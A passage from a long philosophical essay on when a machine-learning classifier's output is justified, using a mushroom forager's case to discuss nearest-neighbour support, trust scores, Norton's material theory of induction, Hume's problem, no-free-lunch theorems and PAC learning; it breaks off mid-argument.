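Part of the explanation is that the neighbours are not an independent check. Training a network brings examples with the same label together in its late layers, where Virani and colleagues looked for neighbours. Whatever leads the network to mislabel an image is therefore likely to move that image close to examples with the wrong label too. The forager's twelve photographs may all be labelled edible because the network has already treated hers as edible.

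### Where to measure closeness

Virani and colleagues list five limits of their method. The search for neighbours takes a lot of computation in layers with many units, and is impractical in the large layers of the best image networks. Large training sets increase the time and memory it needs. Neighbourhoods may be too sparse when there are few examples or many dimensions. The method works only for neural networks. Most crucially, in their view, the distance between two images in the input and early layers is a poor guide to whether they show the same kind of thing.

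The lack of independence is hard to escape because distances between examples mean little in the early layers and become more meaningful as the network sorts the examples by label. Using two late layers was a partial remedy. In Virani and colleagues' traffic-sign test, adding another late layer to the final scores cut the share of attacked images that fixed-radius support accepted from 18.6% to 14%, but it also cut the share of normal images accepted from 74% to 49%.

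Bhushan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Encoder-Based Reliable Classification*, tried to build a better space for comparing images. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it, and a classifier that predicts the label from the same code. Each code had only 16 numbers, and images that look alike were supposed to have similar codes. An image's neighbours were the training images with the closest codes.

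Support alone gave "I know" for 89.7% of normal traffic sign images and was right on 99.5% of those. Under attack, it gave "I know" for 88.5% and was right on none. The attack allowed changes four times as large as those in the earlier test. The space made closeness more informative on normal images but did not help expose the attack, since attacked signs received unanimous support almost as often as normal ones.

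Bhushan and colleagues had anticipated some trouble of this kind and added a second condition. If the reconstructed image differs too much from the original, the program adds a dummy element to the justification, which rules out "I know". With both conditions, the method accepted 57.3% of the normal traffic signs and only 6.7% of the attacked ones, but it was still wrong on every attacked sign it accepted. It accepted 7% of the attacked digits and was right on 80% of those. With support alone, it had accepted 44% and been right on 18% of those.

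These large improvements come from checking whether the image resembles the training images at all, which is close to checking whether it is out of distribution. They don't show that neighbours' labels are better evidence than the earlier results suggested.

### Degrees of support

An epistemic classifier makes no distinction between an input with one neighbour in a hundred whose label differs from the prediction and an input with fifty. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, had already proposed a method that counts such neighbours. For each layer of the network, it finds the 75 training examples nearest to the new input. For each possible label, it then counts the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. It interprets each count using a calibration set of several hundred labelled examples that the developers kept out of training.

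Suppose the mushroom network has four layers, which gives the forager's photograph 300 neighbours, and 12 of them are poisonous. Suppose also that 150 of 750 calibration photographs have at least 12 neighbours whose labels differ from the photograph's correct label. The "credibility" of "edible" is then 150/750, or 20%. This means that a fifth of ordinary photographs have support at least as weak as hers, so 12 conflicting neighbours are not very unusual. The 20% is not the probability that the mushroom is edible.

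Classifying by this method barely changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on digits and from 90.6% to 90.9% on photographs of house numbers. But when Papernot and McDaniel tested unfamiliar inputs, either distorted images or images of classes absent from the training data, credibility was below 10%, while the network's own confidence was between 20% and 50%. They concede that confidence at first appears to track accuracy better on ordinary images, but reply that confidence is almost always above 80%, whereas credibility varies more and is lower on a data set with many difficult images.

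The 20% has this meaning only if the forager's photograph is exchangeable with the calibration photographs. So the method that measures support most carefully also relies openly on held-out examples from the same distribution. (Researchers have also turned the idea on the training data itself. *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets* (2026), a paper on judging the quality of face collections, describes methods that use disagreement among neighbours to find mislabelled examples, which could otherwise mislead a forager who took every label at face value.)

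*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) uses distances instead of counts. Its trust score is the distance from the input to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the predicted class. The method first discards the most isolated training examples of each class, which may be outliers. If the forager's photograph is 2 units from the edible examples and 6 from the poisonous ones, a prediction of "edible" has a trust score of 3. A score below 1 means the photograph is closer to another class than to the predicted one.

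Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a high score means the classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable label given the input. A classifier that does this can still be wrong. If 30% of mushrooms that look exactly like the forager's are poisonous, the Bayes-optimal label is "edible", and a classifier that agrees with it will mislabel 30% of them. Jiang and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the score can predict misclassification. The theorem also assumes that an input sufficiently closer to one class than to another is more likely to belong to the closer one. The proof therefore assumes that closeness is evidence about labels, which a sceptic about local support would want to see argued for.

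In their experiments, trust scores consistently beat the classifier's confidence on five small data sets with few features. On images of digits, house numbers and everyday objects, they improved on it little or not at all, and the authors call the result for a collection with 100 classes essentially negative. The advantage also shrank as the classifier became more accurate. Mushroom photographs have many dimensions and our classifier is already 98% accurate, so the forager would probably learn little from a trust score beyond what the network's confidence already shows. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) trains a model to combine the neighbourhood with the classifier's output, learning from data how much weight to give each.

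### Errors near an input

The forager could also ask how well the classifier does on photographs like hers. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, combine two older criteria for judging a single prediction. The density criterion requires similar examples in the training data, and the local fit criterion requires the model to have small errors on those examples. Twelve similar photographs satisfy the density criterion, but they satisfy the local fit criterion only if the classifier labels them correctly.

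Schulam and Saria start from a different idea, which is to ask how much a prediction would change if the developers had happened to collect other training data. One could find out by redrawing the training set at random many times, retraining the model each time, and measuring how far its predictions for the input spread. To save the retraining, they approximate each new model from the slope and curvature of the original model's training error. They then show that the square of the resulting uncertainty score is approximately

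σ²(*x*) ≈ Σᵢ *r*ᵢ² *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is the model's error on training example *i* and *k* measures how similar that example is to the new input *x*. Large errors on similar examples make the prediction less certain. The similarity *k* comes from the model itself, and two inputs can count as similar because they affect its parameters in similar ways, even if they lie far apart in the original measurements.

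On eight data sets where the task was to predict a number, such as a house price, this score detected large errors better than three alternatives in most cases. One of the alternatives was plain closeness to the training data. On data from a power plant, however, no method did much better than chance. The measure was the probability that a method gives a bad prediction a higher uncertainty score than a good one, and it stayed below 0.56 for all of them, where guessing gives 0.5. So there are tasks on which knowing the neighbourhood hardly helps, even when training and test data come from the same source. (*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a study of predicted benchmark results, uses a similar pair of signals, namely how far several predictions disagree and how much data bears on them.)

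The local fit criterion has the same weakness as training error. If the mushroom network labels every training photograph correctly, its training errors are small in every neighbourhood, so they don't indicate which neighbourhoods are safe and which are dangerous.

Random forests can avoid this problem. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts inputs by a series of questions about their features. Each tree learns from a random resample of the training set, so every example is missing from the training of about a third of the trees. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson, 2025) tests the forest on each training example using only the trees that didn't learn from it. It measures how close two inputs are by how often the trees sort them into the same final group. With this measure, the forest's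 prediction equals a vote of the training examples, weighted by closeness. The nearby examples therefore determine the forest's prediction, whereas the forager's twelve may merely accompany the prediction.

One of their trust scores is the weighted share of nearby examples that the forest labelled correctly when they were held out. If three examples have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the forest got only the last one wrong, the score is 0.8. This gives the forager a track record for photographs like hers, which she lacked on the reliability view. Another score compares how close the input is to its predicted class with how close it is to the other classes, much as Jiang and colleagues do.

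Rhodes and colleagues compared these scores on 72 classification data sets by rejecting the least trusted predictions first and averaging the accuracy of the remaining predictions over all rejection rates. The local track record scored 0.932, hardly more than the 0.929 for the gap between the forest's two highest class probabilities. Comparing closeness to the classes did better, at 0.965, but an older version scored 0.964. These differences are tiny compared with the variation between data sets. Local errors were more useful when the task was to predict a number. Across 35 data sets, prediction intervals based on the errors of nearby examples balanced width and coverage better than two established methods, by a measure that Rhodes and colleagues devised. They state their assumption that training and test data come from the same source.

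Bi's method replaces the neighbour lookup with a second network, which learns to give each input a reliability score, the probability that the input's features carry any information about its label. An optional penalty during training pushes similar inputs towards similar scores, so closeness can still matter, but the forager would see a number instead of photographs. Bi proves that the main network then learns the predictable part of the labels correctly, but the proof assumes that the reliability scores are exact, so it gives no reason to trust them.

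### Looking at the neighbours

If the forager sees the photographs and not only a number, she might notice that all twelve mushrooms are in wicker baskets, as hers is, and that their caps look nothing like hers. She could then check the network's measure of similarity against her own judgment, which would provide the independence that automatic support lacked.

*Fast and Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling of Atmospheric Molecular Clusters* (2025) estimates a prediction's uncertainty from the spread of values among its neighbours in the training data. It also recommends checking whether those neighbours match what an expert would expect. In most of ten examples, the middle half of the neighbours' values included the true value or came close to it.

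How well examples support a prediction depends partly on how the program picks them. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) describes a method that selects examples typical of the predicted class. These examples were farther from the input than its nearest neighbours, at an average distance of 6.9 rather than 4.9. Typical examples may help people see what the class looks like, but twelve typical edible mushrooms wouldn't give much evidence that the forager's mushroom is edible.

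### Checking the outputs of language models

The most ambitious recent version applies local support to language models. In *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, Schmaltz (2025) proposes a verifier that takes an input and another model's output, then either accepts the output as correct or rejects it, leaving a person or another program to handle it. In *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, Schmaltz (2025) describes a simpler form of the method and tests it on classification tasks.

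A network normally turns its scores for the possible labels into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Schmaltz changes this formula in two ways. Starting from the training example nearest to the input, the program counts outwards until it meets an example that the network got wrong or that has a different label. This count, *q*, replaces the fixed base *e* with 2 + *q*. The program also multiplies each score by *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the nearest training example gets farther away. If *z*ᵢ is the score for label *i*, its probability is

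(2 + *q*)^(*d z*ᵢ) / Σ_c (2 + *q*)^(*d z*_c).

Suppose the mushroom network's scores are 2 for "edible" and 0 for "poisonous". The usual formula gives "edible" a probability of 88%. With twelve matching neighbours and *d* = 0.9, the new formula gives 99%. With no matching neighbours and the same *d*, it gives 78%. If the photograph is farther from the training data than any held-out photograph was, *d* is 0 and both labels get 50%, however high the network's scores are.

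The program then accepts a prediction only if it falls in a region where accuracy, estimated from held-out data, reaches a chosen level such as 95% for every class. Schmaltz trained such a system to tell positive from negative film reviews and tested it on further reviews, social media posts, and texts with their words shuffled. He reports that it handled unfamiliar inputs better than existing methods based on the usual formula and still accepted a useful share of ordinary ones. The longer paper also describes using the method to find unnoticed labelling errors in MMLU-Pro, a carefully curated set of exam questions.

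Schmaltz acknowledges that the method doesn't assign a reliable probability to every input, and he considers rejecting the difficult ones a reasonable compromise. He argues that accepted predictions will reach the chosen accuracy, but this argument applies only to new inputs that are i.i.d. with the held-out data, and only on average over the accepted inputs of each class. For other inputs, the evidence for the method is experimental. A forager in Oregon could learn from a small *d* that her photograph is unlike the Danish ones, but if the poisonous lookalike closely resembles them, *d* and *q* would both be high.

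## The view that facts about the domain do the justifying

The forager can't learn about Oregon's poisonous lookalike from her twelve photographs. She doesn't know that two mushroom species look the same but differ in their chemistry. The philosopher John Norton holds that facts about the domain, like this one, determine whether any inductive inference is good.

### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. Both have the form "some As are B, so all As are B". Yet chemists report the melting points of elements after measuring only a few samples, while the conclusion about wax is very shaky. Norton's explanation is that samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for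 various mixtures of hydrocarbons. He calls the fact that licenses an inference its "material postulate". (He says "generally" because some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points.)

Norton argues that requiring the As to be uniform would not repair the general form. Samples of bismuth differ in shape and location, and only have to be uniform in whatever fixes their melting point. If we can't mention such particular facts, he says, "uniform" just means "such that the inference works". John Stuart Mill's principle that nature is uniform has a similar problem. It is false if taken literally, because most things vary, and too vague to use once it is qualified enough to be true.

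Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) gives a more general argument. The conclusion of an inductive inference goes beyond its premises, so there are possible worlds in which the inference fails. Anyone who relies on the inference presupposes that we don't live in one of those worlds, which is a factual claim. The forager's case requires only this first step. Norton adds that no single fact justifies every induction, and concludes that "all induction is local". He supports this second step largely by arguing that nobody has managed to state such a fact, and that argument is itself an induction from past failures.

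A licensing fact can support a prediction more than many further examples would. The series 1, 3, 5, 7 continues with 9 if it lists the odd numbers, with 11 if it lists 1 and the odd primes, and with 2 if it gives the decimal digits of 359/2,645. Galileo found this series in the relative distances that a body falls in successive units of time, and he held that the ratios are the same whatever the unit. Norton reports that this leaves only laws in which the distance fallen in the *t*-th unit is proportional to *t*^*p* − (*t* − 1)^*p*, for some positive *p*. A single measured ratio then determines *p*. If the body falls three times as far in the second unit as in the first, then 2^*p* − 1 = 3, so *p* is 2 and the next distance after 7 must be 9.

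### What connects the photographs to the mushroom

The forager infers that her mushroom is edible because twelve mushrooms that look like it are edible. She could equally infer this from twelve edible mushrooms that were photographed on a Tuesday, as hers was. Her actual inference is better only if mushrooms that look this similar generally belong to one species, and members of one species are generally alike in whether they are safe to eat. The fact about species and safety is much like the fact about elements. The fact about looks can hold in one place and fail in another, so generalizing from a mushroom's looks might be justified in Denmark, as generalizing about bismuth is, but not in Oregon, where it might be more like generalizing about wax.

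If both facts hold, twelve photographs are hardly better than one. In one of Norton's examples, Marie Curie inferred the crystal form of all radium chloride from a few specks, because earlier work had shown that each crystalline substance generally has a single form. If neither fact holds, and no other fact replaces them, even thousands of similar photographs won't help. On the local-support view, agreement among the neighbours counts as evidence without any such fact.

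On Norton's theory, the fact that licenses an inference can be about human customs as well as biology. Suppose Danish pickers put a mushroom in a wicker basket only after they have identified it as edible. This custom would license an inference from the basket to "edible", so a classifier that relies on baskets could give Danish users well-supported predictions. The custom wouldn't support the forager's label, because she put her mushroom in a basket before she knew what it was.

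Norton also distinguishes losing a warranted bet from making an unwarranted one. A history of snowy winters warrants expecting another next year if the climate is stable, even if that winter turns out not to be snowy, but may not warrant it if the climate is warming. The 200 people who received wrong labels in the held-out test lost a warranted bet. An Oregon forager who relies on Danish photographs makes an unwarranted bet, even if her mushroom is edible.

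If she has never heard of the lookalike, though, it seems harsh to call her belief unreasonable. Norton says that licensing facts justify an inference whether or not the person making it is aware of them. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, he explains that he means a relation of support between propositions, which doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. His theory therefore determines whether her evidence supports the label, but not whether she is justified in believing it. For that, she plausibly also needs some reason to think that the licensing facts hold. She could get one from a field guide to Oregon's mushrooms, but not from more photographs from the Danish collection.

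### Choosing among rules that fit the data

Spelda and Stritecky (2024), in *Why and How to Construct an Epistemic Justification of Machine Learning?*, apply Norton's theory to neural networks. Many rules fit the same training examples but disagree about new ones. Developers narrow the choice by regularization, which means any constraint that favours some rules over others, such as a penalty for large weights. Spelda and Stritecky reject the usual defence of regularization, that simpler rules generalize better, as a universal principle because what counts as simple depends on the domain. For example, Norton points out that we would fit sines and cosines to a cyclical process, although they have infinitely many terms when written as polynomials.

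Spelda and Stritecky turn instead to Norton's account of inductive risk, the danger of accepting a conclusion that turns out to be false. A chemist who relies only on the form "some, so all" has little idea how large this risk is. Learning that her sample is an element moves the risk to whether elements are uniform, which she can investigate. Spelda and Stritecky argue that pruning a neural network (removing some of its connections) moves the risk in the same way.

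Their main example is the lottery ticket hypothesis, Frankle and Carbin's 2019 proposal that a large network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task about as well on its own. Researchers search for this "winning ticket" as follows.

1. Give the large network random starting weights and train it.
2. Remove a fixed share of the connections, namely those whose trained weights are closest to zero.
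3. Return the remaining weights to their starting values.
4. Train the smaller network, then repeat the removal until the network is as small as desired.

Suppose four connections start with weights of 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and 0.1, and training changes these to 1.2, −0.05, 0.9 and 0.6. Removing a quarter of the connections eliminates the second, and the others return to their starting weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. A winning ticket given fresh random weights doesn't recover the large network's accuracy, so its success depends on its starting weights and not only on its small size.

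On harder tasks, this procedure worked only when it removed few connections. Frankle and colleagues had more success when they returned the weights to their values from slightly later in training, when the network had become stable. They tested stability by training two copies from that point with the data in different orders. They considered the network stable if error did not rise anywhere along the straight line between the two sets of final weights.

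Spelda and Stritecky want this stability to justify what large networks learn, which uniform convergence bounds can't do. Some bounds based on the trained weights are even worse than those that count labellings, because they grow with the number of training examples while the actual error falls. In Spelda and Stritecky's account, the large network is a general schema whose risk is hard to judge. Pruning fits it to "local facts" in the training data, and so justifies the rule it learns.

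### Whether pruning supplies the right kind of fact

The fact that elements are uniform is useful because it covers samples nobody has tested. The training data contain facts about particular photographs, such as that one shows a brown cap and is labeled "edible". These facts are the premises of the induction, so they can't also justify going beyond them. Pruning adds no information about other mushrooms, since it uses only the training photographs and the weights the network learned from them. If the network has learned to recognize baskets, the connections that detect baskets will presumably survive pruning.

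"Remove the smallest weights and retrain" is also a general schema, because developers can apply it to any data set. Its result depends on the data, but so does the result of "some, so all". We can therefore ask Norton's question about bismuth and wax again here. Why should the procedure succeed on these data and not on others?

Spelda and Stritecky come close to conceding this. They say that the justification holds only if the training examples and all later inputs are i.i.d. draws from one fixed distribution, and they call this a strong inductive inference about data beyond the existing observations. If so, the i.i.d. assumption is the material postulate, and pruning doesn't supply it. (Where it fails, they turn to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's method of weighting models by their past success.)

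Their best evidence for a broader fact is that winning tickets transfer. Researchers found that a small network found using one collection of natural images could learn to classify the objects in other such collections about as well. Its structure may therefore reflect something about natural images in general. That would be the kind of fact Norton has in mind, but it would license the conclusion that this network can learn to classify mushrooms, not that a particular mushroom is edible.

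Another form of regularization that Spelda and Stritecky mention fits Norton's theory much better. Developers can turn expert knowledge into a penalty, so that training discourages rules that conflict with it. For instance, mycologists could supply the species of each training mushroom, and the developers could penalize a network for giving different labels to two mushrooms of the same species. The penalty would express a fact that also applies to mushrooms outside the training set. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) similarly recommends thinking of an inductive rule as a procedure that takes both data and local assumptions as input, although Norton opposes general formal schemes of induction.

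Even developers who add no such penalty rely on knowledge of the domain. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues that machine learning always needs conceptual or theoretical resources to start an inference. In the mushroom case, someone had to decide that photographs were worth collecting, and experts had to decide which mushrooms to label "edible". These choices depend on facts about mushrooms, but the forager still needs to know whether the same facts hold where she is.

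### Relying on causally relevant features

Some writers think a licensing fact is not enough and that the model itself must also use the right features. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes a measure called the Justification Deficit, the degree to which a model's confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features. Its experiments on two benchmarks with known causal structure show that high accuracy does not guarantee a low deficit.

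A classifier that relies on baskets would presumably have a high deficit even in Denmark, where Norton could accept its predictions as long as the custom lasted. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because developers can't tell which features are irrelevant without prior knowledge of the causes, which for mushrooms has to come from mycology.

A sensible reading of "causally relevant" also has to include features that share a stable cause with the label. The shape of a mushroom's cap doesn't make it poisonous, but shape and poison are both effects of the mushroom's biology, and an expert uses the shape to identify the species. If only causes of the poison counted as relevant, the expert's identification would depend on irrelevant features.

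### Being right for the right reasons

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Jonathan Vandenburgh grants that a reliable model may justify belief in its outputs, but argues that such belief may not amount to knowledge. One of his examples is a model that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative images came from different collections, and the model relied partly on how much space there was above the patient's shoulders. It did very well in tests, though that space has nothing to do with Covid-19.

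He compares such cases to a thought experiment about a bus crash. If the Blue Bus company runs 80% of a city's buses, it probably owned the bus that caused the crash. But the figure doesn't seem enough to hold the company liable or to end the investigation, because it isn't connected to this particular crash.

A classifier's accuracy can be equally unconnected to the particular case it labels. Suppose 98% of the mushrooms people photograph are edible. A program that labels every photograph "edible" would err on 2% of new ones, just like the forager's classifier. Hoeffding's inequality would apply to it in the same way, and the argument from reliability would justify believing each label. That belief might be reasonable, but it would not depend on what the photograph shows.

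Vandenburgh calls the missing condition safety. A belief is safe if it is also true in similar situations where one would hold it. To test a model that identifies gulls, for example, one can keep the water in the background and replace the gull with a warbler. If the model still answers "gull", its correct answer on the original picture was unsafe. Researchers ran a similar test on the Covid model by combining healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients' X-rays, and the model performed worse on these images. The forager could put a mushroom she knows is poisonous in her basket and see whether the label changes.

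Similarity here means similarity between situations, not the distance between two inputs. Moving a patient a few centimetres changes many pixels in an X-ray but hardly changes the situation. Conversely, if a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, the situations would be very different even though the images were identical.

A model can also give safe predictions while using an irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh describes a model that has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1 and is also given an irrelevant number *y*, which is 0 or 1 too. It computes *x* + 0.3*xy* and reports 1 if the result exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The calculation uses *y*, but *y* never changes the answer, which is always correct.

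Safety depends on where people use the model. A Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid may give safe diagnoses where SARS is rare and unsafe ones where it is common. Vandenburgh suggests that an error counts as a nearby possibility if it is probable enough, given the model's output. If 2% of mushrooms labelled "edible" are poisonous, a threshold of 1% means the forager never knows her mushroom is edible. A threshold of 5% removes this obstacle, but it does so even for a program that always answers "edible". A probability threshold alone therefore can't separate right reasons from wrong ones, and tests like the one with the gull and the warbler have to do that.

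Vandenburgh largely accepts the reliability view of justification, and his argument doesn't refute it. The argument counts against believing the label only if we also assume that people shouldn't believe what they don't know, a principle he cites with some sympathy. Someone who rejects that principle can agree that the forager lacks knowledge and still hold that her belief is justified.

### How we learn the licensing facts

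The standard objection to Norton is that we learned the licensing facts by induction too. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (2025) explains that, on his view, these facts are often results of earlier inductions, which rested on still earlier facts. For example, mycologists learned by examining some mushrooms that members of a species are chemically alike. If that inference needed another licensing fact, and so on without end, it is hard to see how the forager's belief could be justified.

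Norton first replied, in 2003, that this regress is much less troubling than the one facing universal rules. To justify a rule of induction, we would need a second rule to assess its record, then a third to assess the second. No scientist does this, but scientists routinely trace one fact back to others. He left open where the chain of facts ends, but thought it might end harmlessly in facts of experience.

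Norton (2025), in a summary of *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, compares inductive support to an arch, whose stones hold one another up, rather than a chain. For example, historical records support the reliability of radiocarbon dating, and radiocarbon dating supports dates reached by historical methods. Scientists adopt hypotheses before they have support for them, as builders hold up an unfinished arch with scaffolding. They must then find independent evidence, an obligation Norton calls an inductive debt. Ancient astronomers worked out planetary distances by assuming that the planets' spheres were packed closely together, but never found independent support for this assumption. Copernicus's hypothesis also gave distances, and later physics supported it.

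Norton accepts that such support is circular, but thinks a circle does harm only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the facts undetermined. Scientists can usually fix either problem by revising a claim or finding more evidence. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* doubts that he escapes the regress. In the epilogue to *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton says that if he fails, his theory is no worse off than any other account of induction.

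This is a good answer to someone who asks why the forager should rely on species rather than baskets. We have many independent reasons from biology to expect members of a species to share their chemistry, but few reasons to expect people to keep using baskets the same way. It is a weaker answer to someone who doubts that any past regularity will continue, since all the supporting evidence comes from the past.

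### Random sampling as a local fact

The reliability view might seem to satisfy Norton's requirement already. He says that we can infer from a sample to a population because someone drew the sample at random, giving each member an equal chance of selection. Random sampling is therefore a local fact that licenses an induction. If the test photographs and the forager's photograph are random draws from one population, that fact licenses her argument from the 2% error rate, and she doesn't need to know anything about species or poisons.

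I.i.d. sampling therefore removes much of the conflict between the two views. Norton also says that trusting a reliable method involves a belief about the world, because any method's success depends on what the world is like. A defender of the reliability view can agree, since the argument from the test score includes the premise that the new photograph comes from the same distribution. Norton's theory explains why that premise matters so much.

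The two views still differ over what the forager can infer when random sampling doesn't support the inference. Members of a species are alike in their chemistry, including mushrooms that nobody sampled. If an expert in Oregon confirms that the forager's mushroom belongs to an edible species, the forager has good grounds for believing the label even though the Danish error rate no longer applies.

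Norton (2025), in a chapter also titled *The Material Theory of Induction*, allows probabilities when we may treat an individual as if randomly sampled. But he thinks background facts must support this treatment, and warns that without them the probabilities may be spurious. So if the forager has only the error rate, she still needs a reason to treat her Oregon photograph as a random draw from the Danish collection.

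## The view that the i.i.d. assumption begs the question

Even a forager who stays in Denmark needs a reason to believe that her photograph comes from the same distribution as the test photographs. Experts have identified the mushrooms in the test photographs, but nobody has identified hers, so this premise is a claim about how an unexamined case relates to the examined ones. David Hume argued in 1739 that nobody can support a claim of this kind without assuming it.

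### Hume's dilemma

Hume held that all reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones relies on a principle that nature is uniform, and he asked what could support that principle. Logic can't prove it, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change. Given all 10,000 test results, the classifier could still mislabel every mushroom that anyone photographs from tomorrow on. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald, in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that logic leaves open the possibility that induction will usually fail, not just that it will sometimes fail.

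Experience can't support the principle either. Past uniformity is a reason to expect uniformity tomorrow only if the past is a guide to the future, which is what's in question. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz, 2024) repeats a parody by the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Someone who always expects the opposite of what has happened before has usually been wrong, so by his own method he should expect to be right next time. The argument that induction will work because it has worked before has the same form, so it gives no reason to prefer induction to his method.

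The developers might say that they have released five earlier classifiers, each of which made about as many mistakes in use as in testing. But this helps the forager only if the sixth release is like the first five, so the developers are making the same kind of assumption about releases instead of photographs. Spelda and Stritecky (2021), in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, describe two tiers of induction. A model infers labels for new inputs from its training examples, and people infer that a model that worked where it was tested will work in the next place. The test accuracy carries over only if the people are right.

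Weaker assumptions than i.i.d. don't avoid the problem. Exchangeability is also a claim about unseen cases. Spelda and Stritecky make the same point about invariant risk minimization, which trains a model on data from several environments so that it uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. For example, developers could train on photographs from Denmark, Sweden and Poland and discard any feature that predicts poison in only one country. They would still be assuming that what holds in all three countries also holds in a fourth.

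Hume's argument applies as much to a mycologist who identifies the mushroom by hand as it does to the classifier, so it gives the forager no reason to trust the classifier less than the mycologist. Two more recent arguments are specifically about learning algorithms.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Suppose mushrooms come in only three kinds, with brown, white and red caps, and each kind is either edible or poisonous. There are then eight possible worlds. The training examples show that brown and white caps are edible, which leaves two worlds, one where red caps are edible and one where they are poisonous. Whether a method predicts that red caps are like the others or that they differ, it is right in exactly one of these two worlds. The same is true for the other three ways of labelling brown and white caps. So every method that turns examples into a prediction is right about red caps in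 exactly four of the eight worlds.

The computer scientist David Wolpert proved general versions of this result in the 1990s. If we give equal weight to every possible way of labelling the inputs, every learning algorithm has an expected error of 50% on inputs outside its training set. Wolpert concluded that choosing the model with the best score on held-out examples has no more formal justification than choosing the one with the worst. The theorem holds even when all the examples are independent draws from one distribution.

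This is consistent with the Hoeffding guarantee, which also holds for every distribution, although the two seem to conflict. If we give equal weight to every labelling of a vast number of possible photographs, nearly all the weight goes to labellings on which our classifier is wrong about half the time. Under such a labelling, it would almost never make only 200 mistakes in 10,000. But if it did, the equal weighting would commit us to calling the score a fluke and to giving the next unseen photograph a 50% chance of being mislabelled, however good the score was.

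Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore reply that the theorem presupposes a world in which learning is impossible. Weighting all the worlds equally amounts to assuming that the colours we have seen tell us nothing about the others. We could instead give equal weight to there being zero, one, two or three poisonous kinds, and divide each share equally among the worlds with that number. The world where all three kinds are edible then gets a weight of 1/4, and the one where only red caps are poisonous gets 1/12. After seeing edible brown and white caps, we would give red caps a 75% chance of being edible. This weighting looks just as even-handed as the other, and logic alone doesn't favour either.

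Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, stresses that his results extend beyond the uniform weighting. He says that for any two algorithms, loosely speaking, as many weightings favor the first as favor the second. Sterkenburg and Grünwald had already criticized an earlier version of this argument, because counting weightings equally is itself a uniform weighting over weightings. They also ask why we should assign probabilities to possible worlds at all, and argue that anyone who says all algorithms are equivalent has to justify the weights that claim relies on.

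They accept a weaker conclusion, which needs no weights. Every method that uses only data does badly in some world where another method does well. In our example, the method that expects red caps to be like the others fails if only red caps are poisonous. So every such method has a bias that suits it to some worlds and not others. Mathematics can't show that we live in one of the suitable worlds, which is Hume's point about proof applied to algorithms.

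### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't conclude that all algorithms are equally unjustified. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of a logical error. Every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that there is one assumption, such as the uniformity of nature, that every induction needs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore give an algorithm two inputs, the data and a model. The model is a set of candidate rules or probability distributions that expresses what the user assumes about the problem.

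Suppose the model for our three kinds contains two rules, "all kinds are edible" and "all kinds are poisonous". An algorithm that picks the rule with the fewest errors on the examples picks "all kinds are edible". An algorithm that picks the rule with the most errors picks "all kinds are poisonous", which was wrong about brown and white caps. If one of the two rules is true, the first algorithm is right about red caps and the second is wrong. So relative to this model, we have a reason to prefer the first algorithm, even though the no-free-lunch theorem still holds.

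In realistic cases, the guarantee is that with enough examples the chosen rule will probably be almost as good as the best one in the model, even if none is perfect. Bayesian methods, which start from a probability distribution over hypotheses and update it on the data, have a similar justification. Anyone who holds the beliefs that the starting distribution expresses must also believe that the Bayesian method is the best.

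The justification is only as good as the assumptions in the model. If the developers had assumed instead that exactly one of the three kinds is poisonous, the same algorithm would have inferred from the same examples that red caps are poisonous. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the assumptions need support, which leads to the same regress as in Norton's theory. Their account explains why a sensible algorithm is better than a perverse one given the same assumptions. But the standard guarantee for picking the rule with the fewest errors also assumes i.i.d. sampling, so it doesn't help the forager show that her photograph comes from the same distribution as the training examples.

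### The argument that PAC learning is circular

In 1984, Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of learning now called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". An algorithm learns in this sense if, given enough i.i.d. examples, it will probably return a rule with a small expected error. The user chooses how small and how probable. For instance, she might want at least 99% of possible training sets to yield a rule that errs on at most 5% of new cases.

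Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, argue that this guarantee is circular when the goal is to learn a true probability, meaning the actual chance of an event given everything that has happened so far. Suppose the forager wants to know the chance that a mushroom is poisonous rather than just a label. That chance is 2% in some weeks and 30% in others, depending on which species are fruiting, but her program always outputs 2%. The argument runs as follows.

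1. The PAC error is the share of cases in which the program's answer is wrong. Here, the answer is wrong in the weeks when the true chance is not 2%.
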